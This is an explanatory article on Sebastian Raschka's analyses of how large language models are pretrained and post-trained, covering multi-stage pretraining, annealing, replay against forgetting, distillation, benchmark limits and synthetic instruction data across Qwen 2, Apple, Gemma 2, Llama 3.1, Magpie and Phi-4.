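# Sebastian Raschka on how large language models are pretrained and post-trained

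## Raschka's 2024 articles and the basic steps of training

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that produce text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Developers train them in two broad phases. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text that runs to trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers in ways people like. Developers of the early GPT models relied on pretraining alone, and ChatGPT popularised the second phase. Companies still differ on how to carry out both. In August 2024 Sebastian Raschka compared the recently published training pipelines for Alibaba's Qwen 2, Apple's foundation models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

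### The author and the articles

Raschka told Nathan Lambert, in *Interviewing Sebastian Raschka on the state of open LLMs*, that a graduate class on pattern classification drew him to machine learning around 2012, and that he joined the statistics department of the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2018. He later worked as an engineer at Lightning AI, where he maintained LitGPT, a library of readable code for training and running language models. He wrote the textbook *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* and now describes himself as an LLM research engineer. In *About the Ahead of AI Magazine*, he writes that he started the newsletter to help readers keep up with research in machine learning and AI. It had 200,000 subscribers by July 2026, according to his note *200,000 Subscribers*.

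Five of the articles that Raschka (2026) lists in *Blog and Notes* deal with the training of large models:

- *Tips for LLM Pretraining and Evaluating Reward Models* (31 March 2024), on continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text.
- *How Good Are the Latest Open LLMs? And Is DPO Better Than PPO?* (12 May 2024), on two rival algorithms for tuning a model to human preferences.
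- *Instruction Pretraining LLMs* (20 July 2024), on cheap ways to generate pairs of requests and responses, and on using such pairs during pretraining.
- *New LLM Pre-training and Post-training Paradigms* (17 August 2024), the comparison of the four pipelines.
- *Noteworthy LLM Research Papers of 2024* (23 January 2025), a review of twelve influential papers from that year.

In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) gave each year from 2022 to 2025 a main focus. He chose reinforcement learning from human feedback for 2022 and efficient fine-tuning methods for 2023. For 2024 he chose mid-training, the more specialised stages that follow general pretraining, and for 2025 he chose reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The 2024 articles therefore describe pretraining as developers were making it more elaborate, just before reasoning models became the main topic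 of discussion.

### One prompt through the stages of training

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" and the answer is "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." Before a model can process either, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a number. Common words such as "because" usually take one token each, while a rarer word such as "buoyancy" may take two or three.

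Suppose the answer sentence turns up somewhere in the pretraining data. When the model has processed "Ice floats because it is less", it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really comes next, "dense", and turns it into a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln p

If the model gave "dense" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.8 it would be only 0.22. An optimisation algorithm then nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this at every position, so that for a passage of T tokens it minimises the average

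L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given the tokens before it". Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at each step. That is why developers can pretrain on trillions of tokens.

A freshly pretrained model may well assign high probability to true statements about ice, but it is still a poor assistant. If a user types the question about ice, the model may continue with another question, such as why ships float, because quiz sheets and homework pages often list questions one after another.

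Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers collect instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable responses, and train the model to reproduce the responses. Our pair about ice could be one example. The model is still trained to predict the next token, though many developers count the loss only on the response tokens. SFT uses far less data than pretraining. Raschka reports that the Qwen 2 team used 500,000 examples and went through them twice.

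SFT trains the model on one acceptable response per request, so developers use preference tuning to teach it which of two acceptable responses people would prefer. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the question about ice, one that explains density in a sentence and another that takes three rambling paragraphs to do the same, and an annotator picks the short one. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. It can use such pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or work through a separate reward model that scores responses, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

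Raschka uses "alignment" to mean preference tuning. In AI safety, the word usually refers to the wider problem of building AI systems whose goals are safe and stay safe. A model tuned on preferences can still have unsafe goals. Annotators who compare answers about ice are judging accuracy, tone and length, and their choices show little about how the model would behave with access to a company's servers.

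The other labels also vary between sources. Raschka notes that the Qwen 2 team classed its DPO stage as RLHF, while he treats DPO and RLHF as separate. In 2024 he also counted the specialised later stages as pretraining because they keep the next-token objective. He adopted the name "mid-training" for them only afterwards.

### Reading the pipelines of strong models

Hundreds of papers a month propose new techniques for language models, more than anyone could try. Raschka thinks that one of the best ways to find out what works in practice is to look at how developers trained the strongest recent models. This makes sense, because the inventor of a technique often tests it on a small model against a baseline they chose themselves, while a developer who uses it in a run over trillions of tokens risks a lot of money if it fails.

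But developers also adopt or skip techniques for other reasons. In his conversation with Raschka, Lambert remarked that companies converge on a recipe and then stick with it because changing it seems too risky, so a method may stay in a pipeline out of caution. Developers may also skip a method because of timing. When the two discussed why Meta had not used knowledge distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's predictions, for Llama 3.1, Raschka guessed that the largest Llama model had only just finished training and so could not yet serve as a teacher. If he is right, the omission is not evidence against distillation.

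Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 differ in data, size, pretraining method and preference tuning, so comparing the finished models cannot show which of these made the difference. Such reports are more informative when they describe something a team tried and dropped. Alibaba's researchers, for example, trained their smallest Qwen 2 model on 12 trillion tokens but kept the larger ones at 7 trillion, because the bigger dataset had not brought enough improvement to justify the extra training.

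Raschka acknowledges several limits of his material and puts the most stress on how little developers disclose about their datasets. The Qwen 2 team wrote that Qwen models had generated some of the pretraining data but did not specify which models, so Raschka could only assume that they belonged to the previous generation. Apple did not disclose the size of its server model and gave few details of its distillation. Raschka noted that Google had not pretrained Gemma 2 in several stages, but added that the team might have left those stages out of the paper.

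The sample is also skewed, because Raschka could compare only companies that had published fairly detailed reports that summer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. He found what works for developers who publish, and practice elsewhere may differ.

This dependence on publication has since become a matter of dispute. On 1 December 2026 Raschka posted a short note, *What Counts as an Algorithmic Secret in LLM Research?*, in reply to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to protect algorithmic secrets. He discusses how the leading models benefit from publicly shared research. One example from his earlier work is DPO, which both Alibaba and Meta used in 2024. Raschka cites it among the methods that show academic researchers with small budgets can still produce ideas that become mainstream.

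A broad definition of "secret" would hurt Raschka's method, since he can compare only what companies disclose. For now he still has plenty to read, at least from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 he published notes on the technical report for MiniMax M2, and in September he published notes on the training of MiMo-V2.6 Pro.

### The four model families

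The table gives the main figures Raschka collected from the developers' papers. The first row includes a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. All the other models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for each token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Vocabulary (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 (Alibaba) | 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion; also a 57-billion mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion active | 7 trillion for the 1.5, 7 and 72 billion models; 12 trillion for the 0.5 billion model | about 152,000 |
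| Apple foundation models | 3 billion (on-device); server model undisclosed | 6.3 trillion for the server model's core stage | 49,000 (on-device); 100,000 (server) |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2, 9 and 27 billion | 2, 8 and 13 trillion respectively | 256,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8, 70 and 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 128,000 |

The number of training tokens does not rise in proportion to the number of parameters. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained on about 480 tokens per parameter, the largest Qwen 2 model on about 97, and the largest Llama model on about 39. The smallest Qwen 2 model was trained on 24,000 tokens per parameter. Small models cost less to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train them for much longer than their size alone would suggest.

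The vocabulary column helps in comparing the token counts, because a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can cover the same text in fewer tokens. Google's 13 trillion tokens and Meta's 15.6 trillion are therefore not exactly comparable. Raschka's rule of thumb that doubling the vocabulary halves the number of tokens overstates the reduction for English, because most common English words already take a single token and tokenizers seldom let one token span two words. As he also observes, the reduction is larger for program code and for languages other than English.

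A few of his numbers are inconsistent. He gives Llama 2's training set as 2 trillion tokens in one place and 1.8 trillion in another, and credits Qwen 2 with 30 languages early in the article and 20 later. These discrepancies don't change the comparison, but the developers' own papers are a better source for exact figures.

### MMLU and "benchmaxxing"

To compare the models' performance, Raschka used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%. Commonly, the evaluator gives the model a question with its options, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

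The multiple-choice format makes scoring easy and unambiguous, but it leaves out most of what people use a chatbot for. A model that picks the right letter on a physics question may still explain the physics badly, or ignore a request to keep the explanation short. MMLU is therefore a better check on the knowledge a model acquired in pretraining than on the behavior it learned in post-training, which is a weakness in a comparison that gives half its space to post-training.

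In 2024, Raschka noted that the test, like any multiple-choice benchmark, has limitations, but he used it because it remained one of the most popular ways to report performance. He judged that the four families performed "in the same ballpark". Several of the models were missing from the two leaderboards he wanted to consult, LMSYS, which ranks chatbots by human votes, and AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge. That left MMLU and similar tests as the only direct comparison. He also praised Apple for decontamination, the removal of benchmark material from the training data. Without it, a model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

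By December 2025 Raschka had grown more wary of benchmarks. He chose "benchmaxxing" as his word of the year, meaning a push for higher leaderboard numbers that can go so far that the score becomes the goal and no longer reflects general ability. His main example was Meta's Llama 4, which scored extremely well on established benchmarks but disappointed its users. Public test questions end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and he adds that developers often optimise for the tests directly.

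Inflated scores are an old problem in machine learning, but for a long time they did limited harm. Raschka cites a 2019 study of image classifiers, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, to show that scores on a public test set could be too high while the ranking of the models stayed the same, so people could still tell which classifier was better. He no longer thinks this holds for language models, partly because an image classifier has one job, while people ask a language model to translate, summarise, write code and do much else, which no single number can cover.

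He would still keep benchmarks as thresholds. A model that falls below a certain score is probably weak, but of two models above it, the one with the higher score is not necessarily much better. Beyond that, he can only recommend trying models out and constantly writing new tests, which he concedes does not solve the problem. By this standard, the 2024 scores can support the claim that four different pipelines each produced a capable model, but they are not precise enough to show which pipeline was best.

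## Pretraining in several stages

The teams behind Qwen 2, Apple's models and Llama 3.1 all pretrained them in several stages, rather than keeping the same mixture of text and the same settings throughout. In each new stage, they changed the mix of data, the context length (the number of tokens the model can take into account at once) or the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). The objective is still to predict the next token, and the loss is still −ln p.

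### How the four teams divided pretraining

The table shows the stages as Raschka reports them.

| Family | General stage | Later stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 | 7 trillion tokens, context of 4,096 | long, high-quality texts, context of 32,768 (he gives no token count) |
| Apple (server model) | 6.3 trillion tokens, context of 4,096 | 1 trillion tokens with more maths and code, context of 8,192; then 100 billion tokens, context of 32,768 |
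| Gemma 2 | 2, 8 or 13 trillion tokens, depending on model size | none described |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.6 trillion tokens, context of 4,096, then 8,192 | 800 billion tokens, context rising in six steps to 128,000; then annealing |

Alibaba, Apple and Meta all left long texts until late in pretraining, which makes sense because long texts take much more computation. A standard transformer relates each token to all the tokens before it, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A passage of 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million pairs, while one eight times as long, at 32,768 tokens, contains about 537 million, or 64 times as many. Apple's last stage used less than 2% of the server model's training tokens. Meta used about 5% and raised the length gradually, which Raschka thinks likely helped the model adapt. That is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot test it.

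In the middle stage, Apple mainly changed the data, giving less weight to ordinary web pages and more to mathematics and code. A network tends to lose some of what it learned early as it trains on other material, so it makes sense to keep the best text for late in the run.

How many stages a pipeline has depends partly on who is counting. Meta's team doubled the length of the training passages after only 252 million tokens and adjusted the data mix several times during what Raschka counts as the first of three stages. By a strict definition each of those changes would begin a stage of its own. (He also writes that the first batches, of 4 million tokens in passages of 4,096, held about 1,024 tokens. He must mean 1,024 passages.)

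Raschka's account supports a multi-stage pipeline for three of the four model families. He lists it among his main takeaways as a feature that all four seem to share, which contradicts his remark that Google described no such stages for Gemma 2. By his account, all four teams worked on their data mixture.

By December 2025, Raschka had adopted the name "mid-training" for these later stages, a useful term that covers quite different measures. Lengthening the context teaches a model to use distant text, while training on a larger share of code changes what it knows. The claim that "mid-training helps" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these a team did.

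### Annealing and Meta's two figures

Annealing means lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run. The smaller updates let the parameters settle into a good solution instead of jumping around it. Many teams use this final stretch for their best data, and Raschka reports that Meta annealed Llama 3.1 on a small, high-quality mix. When Meta's researchers annealed on the training questions of GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), scores on the held-out questions of the same two sets rose significantly. This gain is hard to interpret because the training and held-out questions resemble each other closely, so the model may have learned the style of the test as well as some mathematics, or instead of it.

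Raschka gives the annealing dataset as 40 billion tokens and says this is 0.02% of the total, but 40 billion is about 0.26% of 15.6 trillion.

Meta used those 40 billion tokens to judge the quality of data, which was not the purpose of the final anneal. A team can anneal a partly trained model with a candidate dataset in the mix and see whether its benchmark scores improve, which takes far less compute than pretraining a new model for every candidate. Raschka notes that the final anneal of Llama 3.1 ran on only 40 million tokens, a thousandth as many.

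The final anneal's 40 million tokens would allow fewer than ten parameter updates, because the model updates once per batch and Meta's batches began at 4 million tokens and grew later. Either the anneal could teach the model almost nothing new, or the published figure is a misprint. The 40-billion-token runs are probably a better guide for anyone who wants to copy the method.

### Adding new data without erasing the old

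A new stage can damage what a model learned in an earlier one, because the updates that fit the new text also change parameters that the old knowledge depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested simple remedies in detail in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, which Raschka covered in March 2024. They asked whether a developer with a finished model and a large new dataset has to retrain from scratch.

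Most developers at the time used a cosine schedule for the learning rate. The rate climbs quickly to a maximum and then falls along a curve:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

Here η is the learning rate, and s runs from 0 at the end of the climb to 1 at the end of training. In these experiments the rate fell from a maximum of 0.0003 to 0.00003. If training simply continues at that final rate, the model adapts poorly to new text. The first remedy is to raise the rate again and let it fall a second time ("re-warming" and "re-decaying"). The second is to mix some of the old data into every batch of the new ("replay").

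Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection. They then trained it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Replayed tokens replaced new ones, so every variant used the same amount of compute. For comparison, the team trained models from scratch on the Pile and the new dataset together. All the continued runs in the table re-warmed and re-decayed the learning rate, and a lower loss is better.

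| Second dataset | Replay | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SlimPajama | none | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| SlimPajama | 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| SlimPajama | from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| German | none | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| German | 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| German | 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| German | from scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the model was trained on the second dataset, its loss on the Pile was 2.17. Training on German text without replay raised that loss to 3.56, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct token in the Pile fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. Using 25% replay prevented most of this increase, and the average of the losses on the Pile and the German text was 1.75, the same as for the model trained from scratch. For the milder change from one English dataset to another, 5% replay was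 nearly enough. In both cases, replay only slightly reduced how much the model learned from the new data.

Re-warming the learning rate to a higher peak made the model adapt better but forget more, while keeping the rate at its lowest level led to the least forgetting but also less learning. The time taken to raise the rate hardly mattered.

Updating an existing pretrained model with SlimPajama takes 300 billion tokens of training, half the 600 billion needed to train from scratch. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, updating with 5% replay gave an average loss of 1.89, compared with 1.87 for training from scratch. Average benchmark accuracy was also close, at 47.7% and 48.0%. Despite the similar loss, the updated model did worse on MMLU, the multiple-choice test Raschka used to compare his four families. It scored 28.8%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, while the model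 trained from scratch scored 37.8%.

At the start of 2025, in *Noteworthy AI Research Papers of 2024 (Part One)*, Raschka summarized the advice as re-warming and re-decaying the learning rate and mixing in about 5% old data. He added that 0.5% and 1% were also effective. That holds for a switch between two English datasets, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not try 0.5% with German, and there was still a lot of forgetting at 1%. They recommend 5% as a default and more for a bigger change in the data.

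Raschka also cautioned that pipelines with several stages might need an adjusted recipe. One reason to agree with him is that the experiments start from a model whose learning rate has already fallen, whereas a team that plans its stages in advance can keep the rate high until the last one and never have to re-warm it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose schedules of this kind, which hold the rate constant for a long period and decay it briefly whenever the developer wants a finished model. The choice of schedule remains unsettled, and on 17 November 2026 Raschka posted a comparison of cosine decay, a stable rate with a late decay, and constant rates combined with averaging of saved models.

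Ibrahim and colleagues also fed SlimPajama to a model one domain at a time. The results were poor, and they advise training on a mixture wherever possible. Apple's second stage fits this advice, since the team shifted the proportions and kept some web text in. Ibrahim and colleagues limit their rules to datasets of at least 100 billion tokens, so the rules don't cover very short stages. That minimum is about the size of Apple's last stage and far above Meta's final anneal.

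Forgetting is also why Raschka remains cautious about continual learning, which means updating models with new knowledge without retraining them from scratch. In December 2025 he saw no substantial breakthrough in it but still named it the likely focus of 2027.

### Distillation during pretraining

Apple and Google also trained some of their smaller models by knowledge distillation, which uses a larger "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" model. Apple made its 3-billion-parameter on-device model by distilling a 6.4-billion-parameter model and pruning it, which means removing some of its parameters.

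Take the beginning "The cat sat on the". Suppose the text continues with "mat", the teacher considers "rug" most likely, and the student gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "rug" 0.2. Ordinary pretraining looks only at "mat":

loss = −ln 0.5 = 0.69

Apple's researchers put a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's top prediction and 0.1 on the true token:

loss = −(0.1 × ln 0.5 + 0.9 × ln 0.2) = 1.52

The loss is higher because the training target now favours "rug", not because the student has become worse. The student would reach the lowest loss at this position by giving "rug" a probability of 0.9 and "mat" 0.1. If the teacher had also put "mat" first, the two terms would merge and the loss would be 0.69 again. Apple's version therefore makes a difference only where the teacher's first guess differs from the text. This can help when the text is odd or contains a mistake, but it can hurt when the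 teacher is wrong.

A single top prediction hides how sure the teacher was. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on the teacher's full distribution, that is, on the probability it gave to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "rug" 0.45, "mat" 0.40 and "floor" 0.15, and the student gives "floor" 0.1. Then

loss = −(0.45 × ln 0.2 + 0.40 × ln 0.5 + 0.15 × ln 0.1) = 1.35

The student now does best by copying all three probabilities, so it learns that "rug" and "mat" are nearly equally likely and that "floor" is possible. With Apple's target, it would learn to give "rug" a high probability even though the teacher gave "mat" almost the same probability as "rug".

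Raschka explains that to provide this richer signal, a developer must first train the teacher and then run it on all the training text. Running it in advance takes a lot of storage, while running it during training may slow training down. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, storing a distribution over 256,000 tokens at each of the 8 trillion training positions would take about 4 exabytes (4 million terabytes) at two bytes per number. Storing only the top prediction at each position would take tens of terabytes.

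In July 2024, Raschka wrote that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was the teacher for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. In August, he wrote only that Google had trained the largest model from scratch and distilled the others, without naming the teacher. The teacher's identity is therefore less certain than his July account suggests.

Apple's researchers found that distillation did not help in their second pretraining stage, which used a larger share of maths and code. Raschka mentions this only briefly, but it is one of the more useful results in his comparison because the team was already using distillation and had good reason to want it to work.

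### Raschka's claim that pretraining has not plateaued

In his review of 2025, Raschka wrote that scaling up data and models still worked but was no longer enough on its own. His example was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and was rumoured to be much larger than GPT-4. It may have been more capable, but people didn't think the improvement was worth the extra training budget. He credited much of that year's progress to better mid-training and post-training, and to models that use more computation on each answer.

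Raschka (2026) says he "kept saying" in 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring next to reinforcement learning. On 22 November 2026, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, he found support for this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just published the company's record of how well its base models (models before post-training) predict text. He hoped developers would adopt the measure for shared safety standards.

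The measure is log-perplexity, the average next-token loss L from the first section, calculated on text that OpenAI kept out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 for an unnamed model. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of this improvement came very recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly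 better than GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

The chart supports Raschka's claim for 2026, but only partly for 2025, when he "kept saying" it. During 2025, most of OpenAI's new base models predicted code about as well as one from 2023. GPT-4.5 is his best evidence for that period, since it shows that a larger model could still achieve a lower loss. OpenAI seems to have found the gain too expensive to build on. Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether more pretraining had stopped improving the models or OpenAI had stopped increasing it.

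The long flat stretch also weakens his remark that log-perplexity still tracks perceived performance well. Log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though users saw large improvements. The reason, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on 4 December, and it too falls over time.

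The measurements may be unreliable. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so it is a poor measure of how well the models predict prose, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI concedes there is not much of it. He also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are and the flat part of the curve would look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

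Raschka expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pretraining, and he expects some of the gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer some experimental support. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest run used about a four-millionth of the computation used for the biggest Llama 3.1 model, so the ratio may not hold for leading models. Still, it suggests that the teams Raschka studied in 2024 had good reason to put so much effort into their data mixtures.

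## Synthetic data and instruction data in training

Some of the data in these mixtures comes from language models. Raschka covered three uses of such synthetic data, which are easy to confuse because two of them involve instruction data:

- Developers can generate requests and responses for SFT, after pretraining has ended. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, made Llama 3 write a dataset of this kind.
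- Developers can add requests and responses to the pretraining text itself. Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, did so with questions about web pages.
- Developers can let synthetic text of many kinds make up a large share of pretraining. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a Microsoft model that got more than half of its training tokens this way.

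All four teams in Raschka's comparison reported using some synthetic data. Alibaba used it in both pretraining and post-training, and also mixed instruction data into Qwen 2's pretraining. Apple added synthetic questions and answers about long texts to its last pretraining stage, and also used synthetic data in post-training. Google and Meta reported using it in post-training.

### Magpie: a chat model that writes its own requests

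Chat software wraps each user message in a template before passing it to the model. Special tokens before the message open the user's turn, and others after it open the assistant's turn. Llama 3 Instruct, the post-trained version of Llama 3, was fine-tuned throughout on text in this format. If a program gives it only the tokens that open the user's turn, the most likely continuation is something a user would type, so the model writes a request. In one of the paper's examples, it asks what material to use for building a nest. The program then adds the rest of the template, and the model answers its own question.

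The model samples its tokens at random, so each repetition can produce a different pair. Magpie needs no example questions, unlike earlier methods, which started from a set of them and tended to produce new questions that resembled them.

Xu and colleagues say that the method also works on models whose developers counted the SFT loss only on the response tokens. The reason is less obvious in this case, since such a model never had to predict a request during SFT. They suspect that the model implicitly memorises the distribution of requests, but they leave the question open.

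The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated 3 million instruction-response pairs in about 52 hours on four GPUs, at roughly $0.12 per thousand pairs. The 70-billion-parameter model generated another million at about $1.10 per thousand. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger model and compared it with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Test | Magpie, 300,000 pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
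| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length) | 25.1% | 22.9% |
| Arena-Hard (win rate against GPT-4 on difficult requests) | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| MMLU | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K | 47.9% | 71.7% |

Raschka writes that the Magpie model beats Meta's, which he mistakenly calls "Llama 2 8B Instruct". That is true on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model judges the answers, but Meta's model is better on the other three tests and far better at mathematics. Few Magpie requests require reasoning. Adding 150,000 generated problems in maths, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1%, still below Meta's score.

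Raschka also writes that Meta used 100 million examples for Llama 3 Instruct. The paper gives "more than 10 million", so his figure is probably ten times too high. Magpie's 300,000 pairs are still at most 3% of Meta's number, and Meta added preference tuning. But the model that wrote the pairs had already been trained on Meta's examples, so Magpie is a cheap way to copy the results of Meta's data collection and could not have replaced it.

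Raschka was sceptical, so he wrote his own version with Ollama, a program for running models locally. It worked, even on a MacBook Air. His trial confirms that the model produces usable pairs, but not that they lead to the scores above. In an FAQ on his website, he recommends checking such data for factual errors, ignored constraints, broken formatting and answers that only restate the request. He also removes duplicates, because repeated requests give too much weight to one behaviour.

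### Questions and answers in pretraining

Cheng and colleagues built what they call an instruction synthesizer to turn any passage of web text into tasks. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on existing datasets that combine a passage with questions about it, such as HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. They computed the loss only on the requests and responses, so the model learned to write tasks for a given text.

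Take an invented passage: "Water is densest at about 4 °C. As it cools further it expands, and ice is less dense than liquid water." The synthesizer might turn it into these pairs:

| Request | Response |
| --- | --- |
| At what temperature is water densest? | About 4 °C |
| Does water expand or contract as it cools from 4 °C towards freezing? | It expands |
| True or false: ice is denser than liquid water. | False |

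The new model then pretrains on the passage followed by the pairs, and the loss covers every token, including the requests. The synthesizer writes about five pairs per passage. In a second round, the synthesizer's input includes an earlier passage and its pairs before the new passage, which leads it to write similar tasks. The training text therefore contains worked examples followed by more problems of the same type.

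For pretraining from scratch, Cheng and colleagues used 200 million web texts (about 100 billion tokens) and ran the synthesizer on a fifth of them. This produced 200 million pairs (10 billion tokens). They compared three training sets. "Vanilla" contains only web text, "Mix" adds the datasets used to train the synthesizer, and "Instruct" adds both those datasets and the synthesized pairs.

| Test (scores in %) | Vanilla, 500M | Mix, 500M | Instruct, 500M | Vanilla, 1.3B | Instruct, 1.3B |
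| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 57.5 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| MMLU | 25.4 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.3 |
| Average of all nine tests | 45.1 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 49.7 |

Raschka concludes from the gap between Mix and Instruct that instruction data helps because it relates to the surrounding text. The evidence is thin. Most of the gap comes from BoolQ, where a model that always answers "yes" would score about 62%. Without BoolQ, the small models average 43.6 for Vanilla, 44.1 for Mix and 44.7 for Instruct. Cheng and colleagues did not train a Mix model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the comparison covers only the smaller size.

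Raschka's article contradicts itself about the number of training tokens. It says that the Instruct model was trained on more tokens than the Vanilla model, but a few lines later it says that all experiments used the same number. The second statement is correct and matches the paper. Raschka added it after one of the paper's authors pointed this out in the comments, but he left the old sentence in place. Because the token counts were equal, the pairs replaced some of the web text, so the Instruct model learned more from slightly less web text.

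The token count leaves out the computation needed to write the pairs. By the usual estimates, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. A 7-billion-parameter synthesizer would therefore need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to read 20 billion tokens and write 10 billion, while training the 500-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would need 3 × 10²⁰. Raschka says the method may be expensive for large datasets, but that developers can reuse the pairs in many projects. At this scale they would need to, because training a single small model would not justify the computation spent on the pairs.

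The method looks better for continued pretraining, which Raschka thinks practitioners care about more. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on biomedical abstracts or financial news and averaged the scores on five tests in each field. All the further training in this table also included general instruction data.

| Model | Biomedicine | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 53.6 | 70.1 |
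| Llama 3 8B, general instruction data only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Vanilla | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 63.9 | 71.9 |

The raw abstracts and news brought no benefit beyond the general instruction data until the synthesizer added questions and answers. In finance, nearly all of Instruct's lead over Vanilla comes from ConvFinQA, a test of numerical questions about financial reports, where the score rose from 62.9 to 74.6.

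The pairs don't have to be perfect. GPT-4 judged 86% of the sampled biomedical responses accurate, 78% of the general ones and 70% of the financial ones.

### Phi-4 and its weakness on facts

Microsoft began training small models largely on synthetic text in 2023. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), phi-1.5 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of "textbook-like" text on 20,000 topics, and its only non-synthetic data was 6 billion tokens of code. Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. In the table, an epoch is one pass through a dataset.

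| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

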